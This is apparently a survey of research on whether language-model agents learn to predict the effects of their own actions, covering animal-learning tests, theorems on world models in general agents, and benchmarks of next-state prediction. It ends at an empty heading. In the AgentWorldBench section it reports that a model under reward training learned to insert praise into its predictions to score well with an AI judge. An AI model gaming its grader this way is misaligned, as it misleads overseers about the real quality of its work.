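# Evidence that language models learn what their actions do and use it to perceive and act

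## What is claimed, and what would count as evidence

Language models began as programs that continue a piece of text. Many now run in a loop with a computer, in which the model writes a command, the computer executes it, and the model reads the result as new text. Researchers want to know whether the models learn to predict the effects of their own actions, and whether those predictions influence how they interpret the results and what they do next. This research draws on control engineering, reinforcement learning (training that makes outputs more likely when they score well on a reward), and nearly a century of experiments on animals.

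Suppose a model running a data analysis issues the command `python analyse.py`, and the terminal returns an error saying there is no module named pandas. The model issues `pip install pandas`, sees that the installation succeeded, and runs the script again, which now works. The model may have known that the installation would clear the error, as most people watching would say. It may also have learned only that this error message and this command go together, since they appear together on a great many web pages, and it would then have typed the same thing.

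### The parts of the loop

The agent is the language model running in this loop, producing actions and receiving observations. An action is any output that changes the environment or what the model receives next, such as a command, click, tool call or motor signal. An observation is what the environment returns after an action, such as the earlier error message. The policy maps what the agent has seen, and its goal, to its next action.

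The environment has a state, here the packages and files on the disk, and the agent usually sees only a small part of it. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The agent never receives this function and can at best learn an approximation of it. That approximation, which predicts what an action will change, is the world model.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes these objects in the standard mathematics of acting on incomplete information. In words, with the bar meaning "given" and "history" meaning every observation and action so far:

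- transition function: P(next state | current state, action)
- policy: P(action | history, goal)
- world model: P(next observation | history, action), estimated from data

The world model uses observations in place of the transition function's states because the agent cannot see the full state. The usual test for a language model, next-state prediction, follows the same pattern. The model must predict the next observation or state from the history and the chosen action.

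Zhu uses "world model" more loosely, for any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics, so a world model in this sense may not predict what an action will do. A representation of only the present state can be perfectly accurate without predicting anything, just as a photograph of a chessboard shows where every piece stands but not how a knight moves. Forecasts that ignore the action can also mislead. A predictor trained on logs of human terminal sessions may forecast success soon after an error, because people usually fix their errors, and it would do so whatever command came next. Zhu notes that such predictors average over the actions in their data, which limits their use for choosing an action. A good prediction score also guarantees little. In Zhu's extreme case, a network compresses every history into the same constant, so it predicts its own next internal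 value without error but carries no information.

The case for expecting world models in language models at all rests on how they train, which is by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything before it. Lay out a record of an interaction as goal, observation, action, observation, action, and that one exercise covers two jobs:

P(action, next observation | history, goal) = P(action | history, goal) × P(next observation | history, action, goal)

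On the right-hand side, the probability of the action is the policy and the probability of the next observation is the world model. A single network can therefore hold both, without a separate part for each. Zhu cautions that a model may produce plausible sequences without accurately predicting what actions do, and that ordinary training on text does not guarantee accurate predictions for unfamiliar interventions or long runs.

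### Four tests and a published criterion

A study of such a model can bear on any of four questions.

1. Does the model predict outcomes? Its answer has to change, correctly, when the action changes and everything else stays the same.
2. Did it learn this from actions and their outcomes? It might instead have learned from people's descriptions of them.
3. Does the prediction change its choices?
4. Does the prediction change its perception, meaning what it takes an observation to show, or where it looks next?

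Learning from outcomes counts whether it happens in training or in context. Training on records of interaction changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. With in-context learning, material in the prompt or history changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights. To show that a model uses its predictions to choose actions, an experimenter has to alter a prediction and check whether the action changes too. A correlation between good predictions and good actions is not enough, because a good policy and a good predictor could share a network and hardly interact. However, a theorem on general agents links broad enough competence to a world model.

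Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, combine most of this in one criterion, the capacity to model "output-input contingencies" and to use the model "in perception or control". It is one of fourteen properties they list that, on various scientific theories, make a machine a better candidate for consciousness. McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that even if a machine had every property on the list, whether it was conscious would remain an open question. We don't have to settle that dispute to judge whether a model predicts the results of its actions and uses the predictions.

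Outputs here are the agent's actions, and inputs are its observations. A contingency is the degree to which an outcome depends on an action, compared with how often the outcome occurs without that action. The agent's model of these contingencies must include some systematic effects, such as the way the whole visual scene shifts predictably when the head turns. The criterion does not require a physical body. Butlin and colleagues accept a system that controls a virtual avatar, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reads the criterion the same way, though some theorists object that perception needs a body.

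Using a model to plan is not enough to meet the criterion. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best human Go players, searched through the expected consequences of possible moves, yet Butlin and colleagues class it as an agent without embodiment. They use "control" to mean mainly correcting a movement as it happens, and "perception" to mean distinguishing changes the agent caused from changes it did not. A language model that predicts the results of three commands and picks the best one is using prediction to guide its choice, but may still not meet the criterion. The four tests are a better standard for language models, because planning is relevant to whether predictions guide action.

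Some writers claim that current systems already qualify. *Position Paper* (2024), which argues for what it calls "agent AI", holds that such a system "learns from the relationship between its actions and environmental outcomes" and so fulfils the principle of embodiment. As support, it says that the system predicts actions from instructions, sensory input and its action history. That gives the system an opportunity to learn the relationship, but doesn't show that it has. Butlin and colleagues were more sceptical about PaLM-E, a robot system from 2023 in which a language model writes plans and a separately trained component moves the robot. Both parts learned by imitation, and the combined system never trained on the effects of its own outputs, so it is hard to see how it would have acquired a model of those effects. The component that moves the robot might detect a block sliding north after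 an instruction to push it east, but it could do so by comparing one observation with another, without having learned how the robot's own outputs affect what it sees.

### Tests that psychologists built for animals

A rat that presses a lever for food raises the same question as the model that installs the package. The press is a goal-directed action if the rat presses because it expects food, and a habit if, after many meals, the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. Balleine's *Corticostriatal Intrusions* describes two standard ways to tell them apart, and both can be applied to machines.

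Contingency degradation changes how much an action affects the outcome. Suppose an agent has a button and earns a point whenever a light comes on. The light comes on 80% of the time after a press and 20% of the time in equally long periods without one.

contingency = P(light | press) − P(light | no press) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

If the light also comes on 80% of the time without a press, the contingency falls to 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. Light still follows 80 of every 100 presses, so an observer who looks only at presses sees no change. But pressing no longer makes the light more likely, and an agent that tracks the difference between the two rates should stop, at least if pressing takes any effort. If the rate without a press rises to 95%, the contingency becomes −0.15. Pressing now makes the light less likely, and the agent should stop even sooner. Balleine reports that animals and people are highly sensitive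 to these changes, that people's causal judgements shift along with their behaviour, and that changing one action's contingency does not affect performance of the others.

An agent can pass this test without learning what its actions produce. If it keeps only a running score for each action, it will still lose its preference for the button, because its score for doing nothing rises as the free lights arrive. Outcome devaluation distinguishes such an agent from one that has learned what the button does.

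Suppose the agent has thoroughly learned the arrangement with 80% and 20%. The experimenter then makes the light unwanted without involving the button, by telling the agent that each light now subtracts a point, and offers the button again with no feedback. An agent that predicts outcomes can work out the new values before acting. Pressing is worth 0.8 × (−1) = −0.8 and waiting is worth 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2, so it waits on the first trial. An agent that repeats rewarded responses still has its old scores, 0.8 for pressing and 0.2 for waiting, so it presses.

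Experimenters usually run the test without feedback, because with it the two agents would soon behave alike. If the score-keeping agent moves its score a tenth of the way towards each new result, its score for pressing will fall below its score for waiting after about five presses on average. With a language model, devaluation takes a single sentence in the prompt, but that sentence has to be about the light and not mention the button, because an instruction like "Avoid the button" would test obedience.

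The same problem affects the model at the terminal, which changed its command after the error had arrived. Balleine notes that rats pressing out of habit also cut back quickly once a press brings something unpleasant, apparently because goal-directed control takes over again. A quick correction after a bad result is therefore weak evidence of what governed the behaviour before it.

The effects of practice and brain damage in rats are also relevant to testing machines. Early in training, rats' lever presses respond to changes in both contingency and value, but after long practice they respond to neither. Damage to circuits linking the prefrontal cortex to part of the striatum leaves rats pressing as if nothing had changed, while shutting down a different circuit makes well-practised habits sensitive to such changes again. The same lever press can therefore come from habit or from a process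 that is sensitive to these changes, and an experimenter could not tell which by counting presses during ordinary performance.

It is also possible to state the consequence of an action without using that knowledge to choose what to do. Balleine's group found that people with schizophrenia could describe the immediate relation between their actions and the consequences, but adjusted their actions very poorly when an outcome lost its value. Similarly, a language model that correctly answers a question about what a command will do has shown that it can predict the consequence, but whether it uses that prediction to choose its actions has to be tested separately.

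The psychologist Edward Tolman removed reward from the learning phase. In 1930 he and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze, in an experiment that Macmillan's *Latent Learning* summarises. Rats that found food at the end from the first day made steadily fewer errors, while rats that never found food kept making many. The third group found food only from day 11, and on day 12 their errors fell sharply. A single rewarded run could hardly have taught them the maze. Tolman concluded that they had learned its layout while wandering and showed it only once there was food to gain, and he called this latent learning. Release from the maze may already have been a small reward, but the design still transfers well. An agent can explore without a goal, then be given one and scored on its first attempts. If it does well at once, it must have learned what its actions do, because no earlier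 reward for that goal could have taught it which responses to repeat.

### Forward models and efference copies

Research on movement supplies the link to perception. A forward model predicts the sensory result of a movement from the current state of the body and the motor command. Physiologists hold that when the nervous system sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called the efference copy, to the circuits that make this prediction.

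For example, when a person looks to the left, the image sweeps across the retina, but the room seems to stay still. When the same person gently pushes the side of the eyeball with a finger, the image also sweeps, but the room seems to jump. In the first case, the brain uses its command to the eye muscles to predict the sweep and discount it. The finger moves the eye without that command, so the brain treats the sweep as a change in the room.

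Butlin and colleagues describe the same function more generally. An agent that predicts the sensory effects of its own movements can attribute any remaining changes in its input to the environment. It can also recognise when something else has moved it, because its input changes as it usually does when the agent moves, but without a matching output. Forward models, which make these predictions, also help to correct a movement under way, since they provide a limb's expected position before slow feedback arrives. Butlin and colleagues found few AI systems that used a forward model for these purposes. They gave as a good example a 2021 system by Friedrich and colleagues, which combined a forward model with delayed sensory input to estimate its current state, though it controlled only fairly simple virtual limbs.

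The mathematics of state estimation, which Zhu sets out, shows where the action enters:

P(state | history so far) ∝ P(observation | state) × P(state | earlier history, last action)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The agent forms an expectation of the state from its last action, then weights that expectation by how well the new observation fits. An agent should therefore read the same observation differently after different actions. Suppose an agent lists the contents of a folder and finds it empty. If its previous command deleted the files, the listing confirms that the command worked, but if that command only read the files, something else has removed them. An experimenter can test this by holding the listing fixed, varying the command before it, and checking whether the model's account of the situation changes.

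In the button example, we can calculate how confident an agent should be that its press caused the light. If the light comes on 80% of the time with a press and 20% without, and a press never prevents it, then the light follows about 80 of every 100 presses and would have come on anyway in about 20 of those cases. An agent that sees the light after pressing should therefore be 75% confident that its press caused it. If the light also came on 80% of the time without a press, that confidence should be zero, even though the light would look the same.

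### Rival explanations

An agent can perform well in the loop for at least four reasons other than having learned what its actions do and using that knowledge. For language models, the hardest to exclude is recall of training text, which, as Zhu points out, contains extensive descriptions of events, actions and consequences. Recall is compatible with having a world model, since a model could have built a good predictor from reading, but it undercuts the claim that the model learned from acting. To exclude recall, researchers can test the model in an environment whose rules no text contains, such as an invented game or one where a familiar command now does something else.

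A system trained by reinforcement learning may repeat rewarded actions without having learned what they do. Butlin and colleagues discuss a virtual rodent, a simulated rat body with 38 degrees of freedom that learned four tasks by reinforcement. Its network could plausibly have learned a model of how its movements changed its inputs. But nothing in its surroundings changed except through its own movements, and a repertoire of stock movements such as running, jumping and rearing may have been enough for the tasks. They considered AdA, DeepMind's agent for a wide range of simulated tasks, a stronger candidate, partly because its training included an explicit prediction objective. More generally, they conclude that researchers can know a system's architecture, training and behaviour and still not know whether it relies on a learned model. In that case, researchers have to examine the system's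 internals.

Failure is also ambiguous. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that consistently fails may have the goal but lack the ability. The study therefore ran standard capability tests before altering the environment, and it used probes, small classifiers that learn to read information from a model's internal activations. Predictions need the same care, because an agent that keeps pressing a useless button may have lost count rather than failed to learn what the button does.

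A system's good performance sometimes comes from parts outside the model. The harness is the software that passes the model observations, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Some harnesses also retry failed commands, maintain a map or block illegal moves. Other systems consult a separate simulator before they act, a design that Zhu distinguishes from one in which the policy itself has learned to predict. A good choice made with a separate simulator is evidence that the system as a whole predicts, but it leaves open whether the model issuing the commands does. Researchers can test this by keeping the model and removing the other parts one at a time.

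Language models also write fluent explanations of their actions afterwards. A model asked why it installed a package may well answer that it expected an error to go away, whether or not that expectation played a part, because a person would give that reason. A prediction written before the action is better evidence, since the outcome can prove it wrong, but it may not influence what the model does. A stronger check is to edit the prediction, replacing "the error will disappear" with "this will delete the data", and see whether the model still issues the command.

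## What competent behaviour implies in theory

An agent that reaches many different goals presumably knows something about what its actions do. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published a theorem that people usually quote as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the proof shows less than this. Under strong assumptions, it shows that a controller that keeps its environment as orderly as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. A controller that does the same thing in every state would meet that condition. Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result. If an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, anyone who can set its goals can work out an approximate transition function for its environment from its choices.

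### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, the transition function stays the same over time, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. A terminal where a command can permanently destroy a file breaks the last condition.

A basic goal is to reach a certain state, sometimes while taking a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can be combined into a sequence that the agent must complete in order, and sequences can be joined by "or" to give the agent a choice. The depth n is the number of basic goals in the longest sequence. In an example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either make a series of repairs to a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely each repair is to work, so the robot's choice gives information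 about those probabilities.

The agent never randomises its choice of action. For every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, δ = 0.1 requires this agent to succeed at least 54% of the time.

Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate recovered from the agent's choices then satisfies

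|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.24 at n = 11, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. At n = 101 the bound is 0.07. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed at only a tenth of the best possible rate, but its bound is also 0.07 at n = 901.

The guarantee is weakest for rare outcomes. If a command wipes the disk once in a hundred runs, then P = 0.01, and the bound at n = 101 and δ = 0.1 is 0.015. This is larger than P, so the guarantee still allows an agent to treat a wipe as impossible.

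### Reading probabilities off choices

The proof works by questioning the agent. Suppose the agent has the button from the previous section, where a press is followed by a light 80% of the time, and a dial that it must turn left or right before it does anything else. It must then press the button ten times. Turning the dial left commits it to getting the light at most k times, and turning it right commits it to getting the light more than k times. The agent can't influence the light except by pressing, so its only real decision is which way to turn the dial.

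An agent that always takes the better option turns right when k is small and left when k is large. It turns right at k = 7, because the chance of more than seven lights is 68%, and left at k = 8, because the chance of more than eight is only 38%. Switching at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. A less competent agent may switch in slightly the wrong place. With δ = 0.5 it could still turn right at k = 8, since 38% is more than half of the 62% chance of eight or fewer lights. At k = 9 the chance of more than nine is only 11%, so it has to turn left. Its switch comes at 8 or 9.

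Ten presses make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt counts as two sub-goals (get to the button and press it, then get the outcome) and turning the dial adds one. More presses locate the switch more precisely, so the error shrinks as n grows. Repeating the questions for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. The agent only has to be good at the goals the questions use, roughly n for each transition, rather than at every goal of depth n.

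Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, found simpler questions that work faster. In each one, the agent chooses between getting the light some number of times in a row and failing to get it some number of times in a row. If P = 0.8, a perfect agent prefers seven lights in a row (21%) to a single failure (20%), but prefers a single failure to eight lights in a row (17%). Those two choices alone show that P is between 0.797 and 0.812.

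### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of their procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with goals of increasing depth. The table gives the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

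| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals helped most when the agents had plenty of experience. After 500 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state only about five times on average, and asking it more questions could not reveal information it had not learned.

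Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The procedure still worked, and the error fell with goal depth at about the rate the theorem predicts, provided that the agents did well on average. This is encouraging because real agents nearly always fail at some goals. However, these agents had learned an explicit model of the environment and planned with it. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is a fair test of extracting a model from behaviour, but it doesn't show that a network trained without an explicit model acquires one.

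*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version that requires good performance only on average across the test goals. Its guarantee is weaker, because the bound on the average error stays above the agent's average shortfall from the best possible success rate, however long the goals get.

### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound has n − 1 in its denominator, so it gives no information at n = 1. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no proof could give an informative bound in this case. Consider an agent that is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states at the next step". Its choices would also be optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, because no choice there could be wrong. In such an environment the light might follow a press 5% of the time or 95% of the time, so an observer who knows only the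 agent's choices can't put any limit on the probability that a press turns on the light.

The agent's choices still show how its actions rank by their likelihood of achieving a goal. If the agent presses when its goal is the light, then pressing must be at least as likely to produce the light as waiting. Knowing which command usually clears an error message is knowledge of this kind, and a language model could complete many short tasks with nothing more.

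An agent that plans far ahead can also contain little information about its environment if it has only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much an outsider learns about an unknown environment from the policy that maximises a single reward over time. If every transition function is equally likely at the start, each possible policy is, by symmetry, the best one in an equal share of environments. The number of bits gained by learning which policy is best is therefore the number of states times log₂ of the number of actions. That is about 46 bits for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, which has 1,900 independent transition probabilities. A system trained to win one game could therefore play it perfectly while containing very little information about the game's transition function.

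### Randomised agents and hidden states

Language models usually choose their outputs partly at random, and they see only part of the environment's state, so the original theorem doesn't cover them. Cifuentes extends it to both cases. A randomised agent must have δ below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin at every either-or goal gets at least half the best success rate, yet its choices reveal nothing about the environment. The bound is also looser, at 0.12 instead of 0.07 when P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101.

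Whether the result extends to hidden states depends on how the goals are defined. Cifuentes defines them by the true state, even where the agent can't see it, so the agent may achieve a goal without knowing it. With no time limit, the agent can do as well as possible on the test goals by choosing its first action correctly and then moving at random. If the goals concern observations instead, the result can fail. When every state looks the same, for example, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition function, so nobody could recover the function from the policy. A command that hides error messages achieves the goal "the terminal shows no error", which is about observations, but not "pandas is installed", which is about the true state.

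Nayebi works with tests on future observations. Competence at these tests can't identify the true transition function, because different hidden mechanisms can produce identical observations. But it does require a memory that distinguishes histories when they lead to sufficiently different predictions. This result is more relevant to a language model at a terminal, since the most the model can learn from acting is which observations follow which histories and commands.

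Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study an agent that has to work out which of several environments it is in. If two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that state with a different memory in each. That difference might be only a flag marking the environment. To decode transition probabilities from the memory, Yamin and colleagues also have to assume that the memory is good enough to estimate how well each action would do on a set of probe goals.

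Nayebi shows that even a perfect transition function doesn't generally settle what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. In the earlier example, the agent should be 75% confident that its press caused the light, assuming that a press never prevents the light. Without that assumption, the same two rates are compatible with any probability from 75% to 100%. An agent that has to tell its own effects from other changes may therefore need to know more than the theorem guarantees.

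### Can the world serve as the model?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that "the world is its own best model". He thought intelligent behaviour could come from a tight loop of perceiving and acting, with no internal representation of the world, because an agent can observe the world when it needs a fact. Richens and colleagues accept that much of the evidence supports him, since systems trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. But they argue that a sufficiently general agent will have learned the transition function even if its designers built no component to store it.

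The disagreement depends on whether the agent can try its actions before committing to one. In the proof, it has to turn the dial before the first press, so it can't test how often the light comes on. If it could press the button a hundred times first, it could count how often the light came on and then choose, with no prior knowledge of this button. Many software tasks allow this kind of testing. A coding model can edit a file, run the tests and undo the edit if they fail, so it may score well even if it predicts poorly what its edits will do. But it can't undo a command that emails ten thousand customers. Brooks's view therefore remains plausible for work where checking is easy and mistakes are reversible, and the theorem is most relevant where checking is difficult or mistakes are permanent.

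### From the theorem to language models

Language models now complete long tasks of many kinds, but the theorem doesn't yet let us conclude from this that they contain world models. It assumes near-optimal success on goals that test each transition, whereas a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks completed from a list that people chose. A model could finish a hundred-step coding task by repeating a few familiar commands, which wouldn't show that it had learned what the other commands do. Richens and colleagues tested no language model, and nobody has shown that one meets the premise over a whole environment. However, the proof deals with one transition at a time, so if a model makes the right either-or choices about one command in an environment of the required kind, its policy contains the probability that the command works.

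An agent can contain that information without consulting a prediction. Suppose an engineer writes a table for the button problem that lists "turn right" for every k up to 7 and "turn left" from 8 upwards. An outsider can read 0.8 off the table, but an agent that uses it only looks up its goal and acts. The agent could even pass an outcome devaluation test, as long as the table had an entry for the new goal. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) titled the conference version of their paper *General agents need world models*, and "need" may suggest that the agent relies on its model. The other version's title uses "contain", which is closer to what they proved. They state that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for example to plan.

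A table becomes less plausible as the range of goals widens. The number of possible goals grows so quickly with depth that no table could list them all, and a network that handled them would almost certainly compute its choices from something more compact. This is a good reason to expect a truly general agent to have a shared model, but it is an argument from economy, not part of the proof. A system good at a few hundred kinds of task could still rely on a large collection of separate rules.

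The theorem also holds regardless of whether an engineer wrote the policy by hand or a network learned it from manuals, so it can't show that an agent learned from its own actions and their outcomes. It doesn't distinguish the model from its harness either.

For language models, the procedure may be more useful than the guarantee. An experimenter could give a model either-or goals at a terminal, infer from its first actions the probability it assigns to a command succeeding, and compare that with the probability it states when asked directly. A mismatch would suggest that the stated probability doesn't guide the model's choice. It wouldn't be conclusive, because an agent that plans badly can have learned more about its environment than its choices reveal, as Richens and colleagues note.

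## Tests of whether models can predict the result of an action

The simplest way to find out what a model expects a command to do is to ask it before anyone runs the command. In a next-state prediction test, the experimenter scores the model's prediction against the real observation, which has already been recorded.

### One prediction in full

Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, give an example from a terminal. An agent needs a small web server that runs on Node.js, but the machine doesn't have Node.js. The agent's next action is

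`curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`

The first half requests data from the server, and the second half lays out the reply as neatly indented JSON, a common data format. Without Node.js the server never started, so nothing is listening on port 3000. The request fails, but `curl` prints no error because `-s` silences it. Python therefore receives empty input, which it can't read as JSON, and the terminal shows

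`Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)`

A model that relies on what usually follows this command would predict a block of JSON, because people mostly run it when their server is working. The details of the command matter too, because without `-s` the terminal would also show a message from `curl` that it could not connect.

### GPT-4 as a simulator

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) reports an early large test of this kind, using 31 text games, each built around a piece of science or common sense. GPT-4 received the game's complete state (a list of objects and their properties), an action, and one or two worked examples from another game. In most conditions it also received the game's rules. It then had to write out either the whole new state or only what had changed.

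In one household example, a cup is in the sink and the action is "turn on sink". The game computes the result in two steps: the action turns the sink on, and then the environment's own rules fill the cup with water. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on each step separately and on both together. The table gives GPT-4's best accuracy on transitions where something changed.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | With the game's rules | Without them |
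|---|---|---|
| The direct effect of the action | 77.1% | 70.8% |
| The changes the environment then makes | 49.7% | 24.4% |
| The whole transition at once | 59.9% | 54.1% |

Many of the "environment" changes are indirect consequences of the action, as when a cup fills because the agent turned on the sink. GPT-4 was much worse at predicting environment changes than the action's direct effects. When it had to predict the whole transition at once, it tended to update only what the action had directly changed. An agent with that weakness would have trouble telling a cup it had filled from one somebody else had filled.

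Without the rules, GPT-4 still predicted 70.8% of direct effects, so most of that knowledge must have come from its training. The errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperatures and camera settings.

Wang and colleagues separately scored transitions where nothing changed, because a program that just copied the old state would get all of them right. In a small comparison with people, four of the authors averaged 80% on five games, and GPT-4 averaged 49%. The team had picked games on which GPT-4 did badly, and sampled transitions so that it would get about half of them right. The comparison therefore shows that people can do the task, but not how much better than GPT-4 they would do on a representative sample.

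The paper's most pessimistic conclusion is about long runs. If a model gets each step right 59.9% of the time, its chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that something changes at every step and that any error ruins the run.

### Running an agent inside the predictions

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested long runs directly. In five text environments, they compared general models with two small models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, that they had fine-tuned on records of interaction. GPT-4o produced most of these records by attempting tasks, with 40,000 runs in each of the first three environments below and 70,000 in WebShop. For StableToolBench, the researchers used 160,000 existing examples. A prediction counted as correct only if its text matched the real observation and it was right about whether the agent had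 completed the task.

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (school science) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to online tools) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

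The predictor achieved its near-perfect results in ALFWorld and SciWorld with the help of a full description of the starting state. This description can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer, so the predictor had to keep track of changes but didn't need to infer hidden parts of the starting state. Accuracy levelled off at about 20,000 runs in the three rule-based environments but was still rising at 160,000 examples on StableToolBench.

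To test long runs, Li and colleagues had an agent attempt tasks with the fine-tuned model supplying every observation in place of the environment. They then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment and measured how often the runs succeeded. Their consistency ratio is this success rate divided by the agent's success rate when it works in the real environment from the start. GPT-4o, for example, completed 29.4% of WebShop tasks in the real environment, and 16.5% of its simulated runs succeeded on replay, for a ratio of 0.56.

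Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and 0.67 in WebShop. The TextWorld result suggests that the calculation with 0.599¹⁰ underestimates how often replayed runs succeed. With 70.6% of single steps correct, only about 18% of five-step runs would be free of errors, yet most of the replayed runs succeeded. Some of the states counted as errors were correct but worded differently, and other errors presumably didn't affect the task. The tasks were also easy, since the agents completed 99% of them in the real environment.

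In WebShop, predictions failed mainly at the search page. To predict search results, a model needs information about what the shop sells, which the history doesn't contain. When Li and colleagues began the simulation with real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Given those results, the predictor could apparently predict well enough what clicking and choosing options would do.

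The predictor was also less reliable with agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the WebShop ratio was only 0.16. In a smaller experiment on SciWorld, Li and colleagues replaced 4,000 GPT-4o runs with 1,000 runs from each of four agents. GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49 to 0.81, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.87 to 0.75. This is a problem for using predictions to avoid mistakes, because a model trained mostly on sensible actions has little data on what foolish ones do.

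Li and colleagues did find some benefit to agents. A wrong purchase in WebShop is irreversible because the episode ends at checkout, so Li and colleagues let agents consult the fine-tuned model first and buy only if it predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 61% to 62%. Allowing more checks did not reliably help, and GPT-4-turbo's rate fell back to 25.6% with up to 50 checks. Simulated experience was also useful for training. In SciWorld, an agent trained on 1,000 successful simulated runs did about as well as one trained on 1,000 real ones.

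### Predicting real software

Text games are much simpler than the software that agents now operate. For AgentWorldBench, Zuo and colleagues recorded five agents, including Claude Opus 4.6, working on nine established sets of tasks. They turned the recordings into 2,170 prediction problems across seven domains: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The histories average about 13,000 tokens for terminals and 59,000 for tool calls. For phones, browsers and desktops, the model reads and writes text descriptions of the screen, so the benchmark doesn't test whether it can predict an image.

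Zuo and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare each prediction with the real observation and grade it on format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier turns, realism, and quality (completeness without padding). Anything that follows from the command and the session so far has to match exactly. A plausible guess is enough for files and software that existed before the session began. Process numbers and timestamps need only the right format and range, because no model could guess their exact values.

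Zuo and colleagues also wrote automatic checks for cases with a definite answer, such as whether a forbidden file operation produces an error. The table shows both results for some of the general models and for Qwen-AgentWorld, which they trained specifically to predict environments. The judge's scores run from 0 to 100 but are not percentages of correct predictions.

| Model | Judge's score | Automatic checks passed |
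|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397 billion parameters | 58.7 | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0 | 67.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before the special training | 54.7 | 60.0% |

Qwen-AgentWorld ranks first by less than half a point in the judge's scores, but fourth on the automatic checks. The judge's ranking is somewhat suspect because the final stage of training rewarded the model mostly for scoring well on the same five dimensions. During that stage, the model learned to insert praise into its predicted observations, such as saying that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". Zuo and colleagues took steps to stop this, but a model can fit a marking scheme in less obvious ways. They also tried two judges besides GPT-5.2, and all three ranked the models almost identically (rank correlations of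 0.92 to 0.99). The ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to a quirk of GPT-5.2, though all three judges used the same marking scheme.

The automatic checks also have limits. Some test whether a model follows instructions about how to simulate, which is not quite prediction, and Zuo and colleagues kept only checks whose results agreed with the judge's marking. Still, the special training improved the overall result on both measures, so it probably made the model a better predictor, though it is doubtful that it made the model better than the best general ones. For web search, training raised the judge's score from 30.8 to 37.8 but lowered the pass rate on the checks from 63.5% to 59.0%.

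Web search was the hardest domain for every model under the judge, with a best score of 37.8. As with WebShop, the likely reason is that a model can understand how search works without knowing what is on the web today. Software engineering was much easier, with a best score of 68.5. The trained model could make exact predictions when the history contained the information it needed. In one terminal session, it had seen a file's contents several turns earlier, and it correctly predicted the file's size of 53 bytes by counting the characters one at a time, including line breaks.

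Programs offer an even cleaner test because running the code gives the correct answer. If `x` is 3 and the next line is `x = x * 2`, a model that can follow the program should predict that `x` becomes 6. The line is the action, and the variables are the state. Zuo and colleagues describe Meta's Code World Model (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model trained on actions and observations from code interpreters and isolated software environments so that it could simulate execution step by step.

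### When the words match and the facts do not

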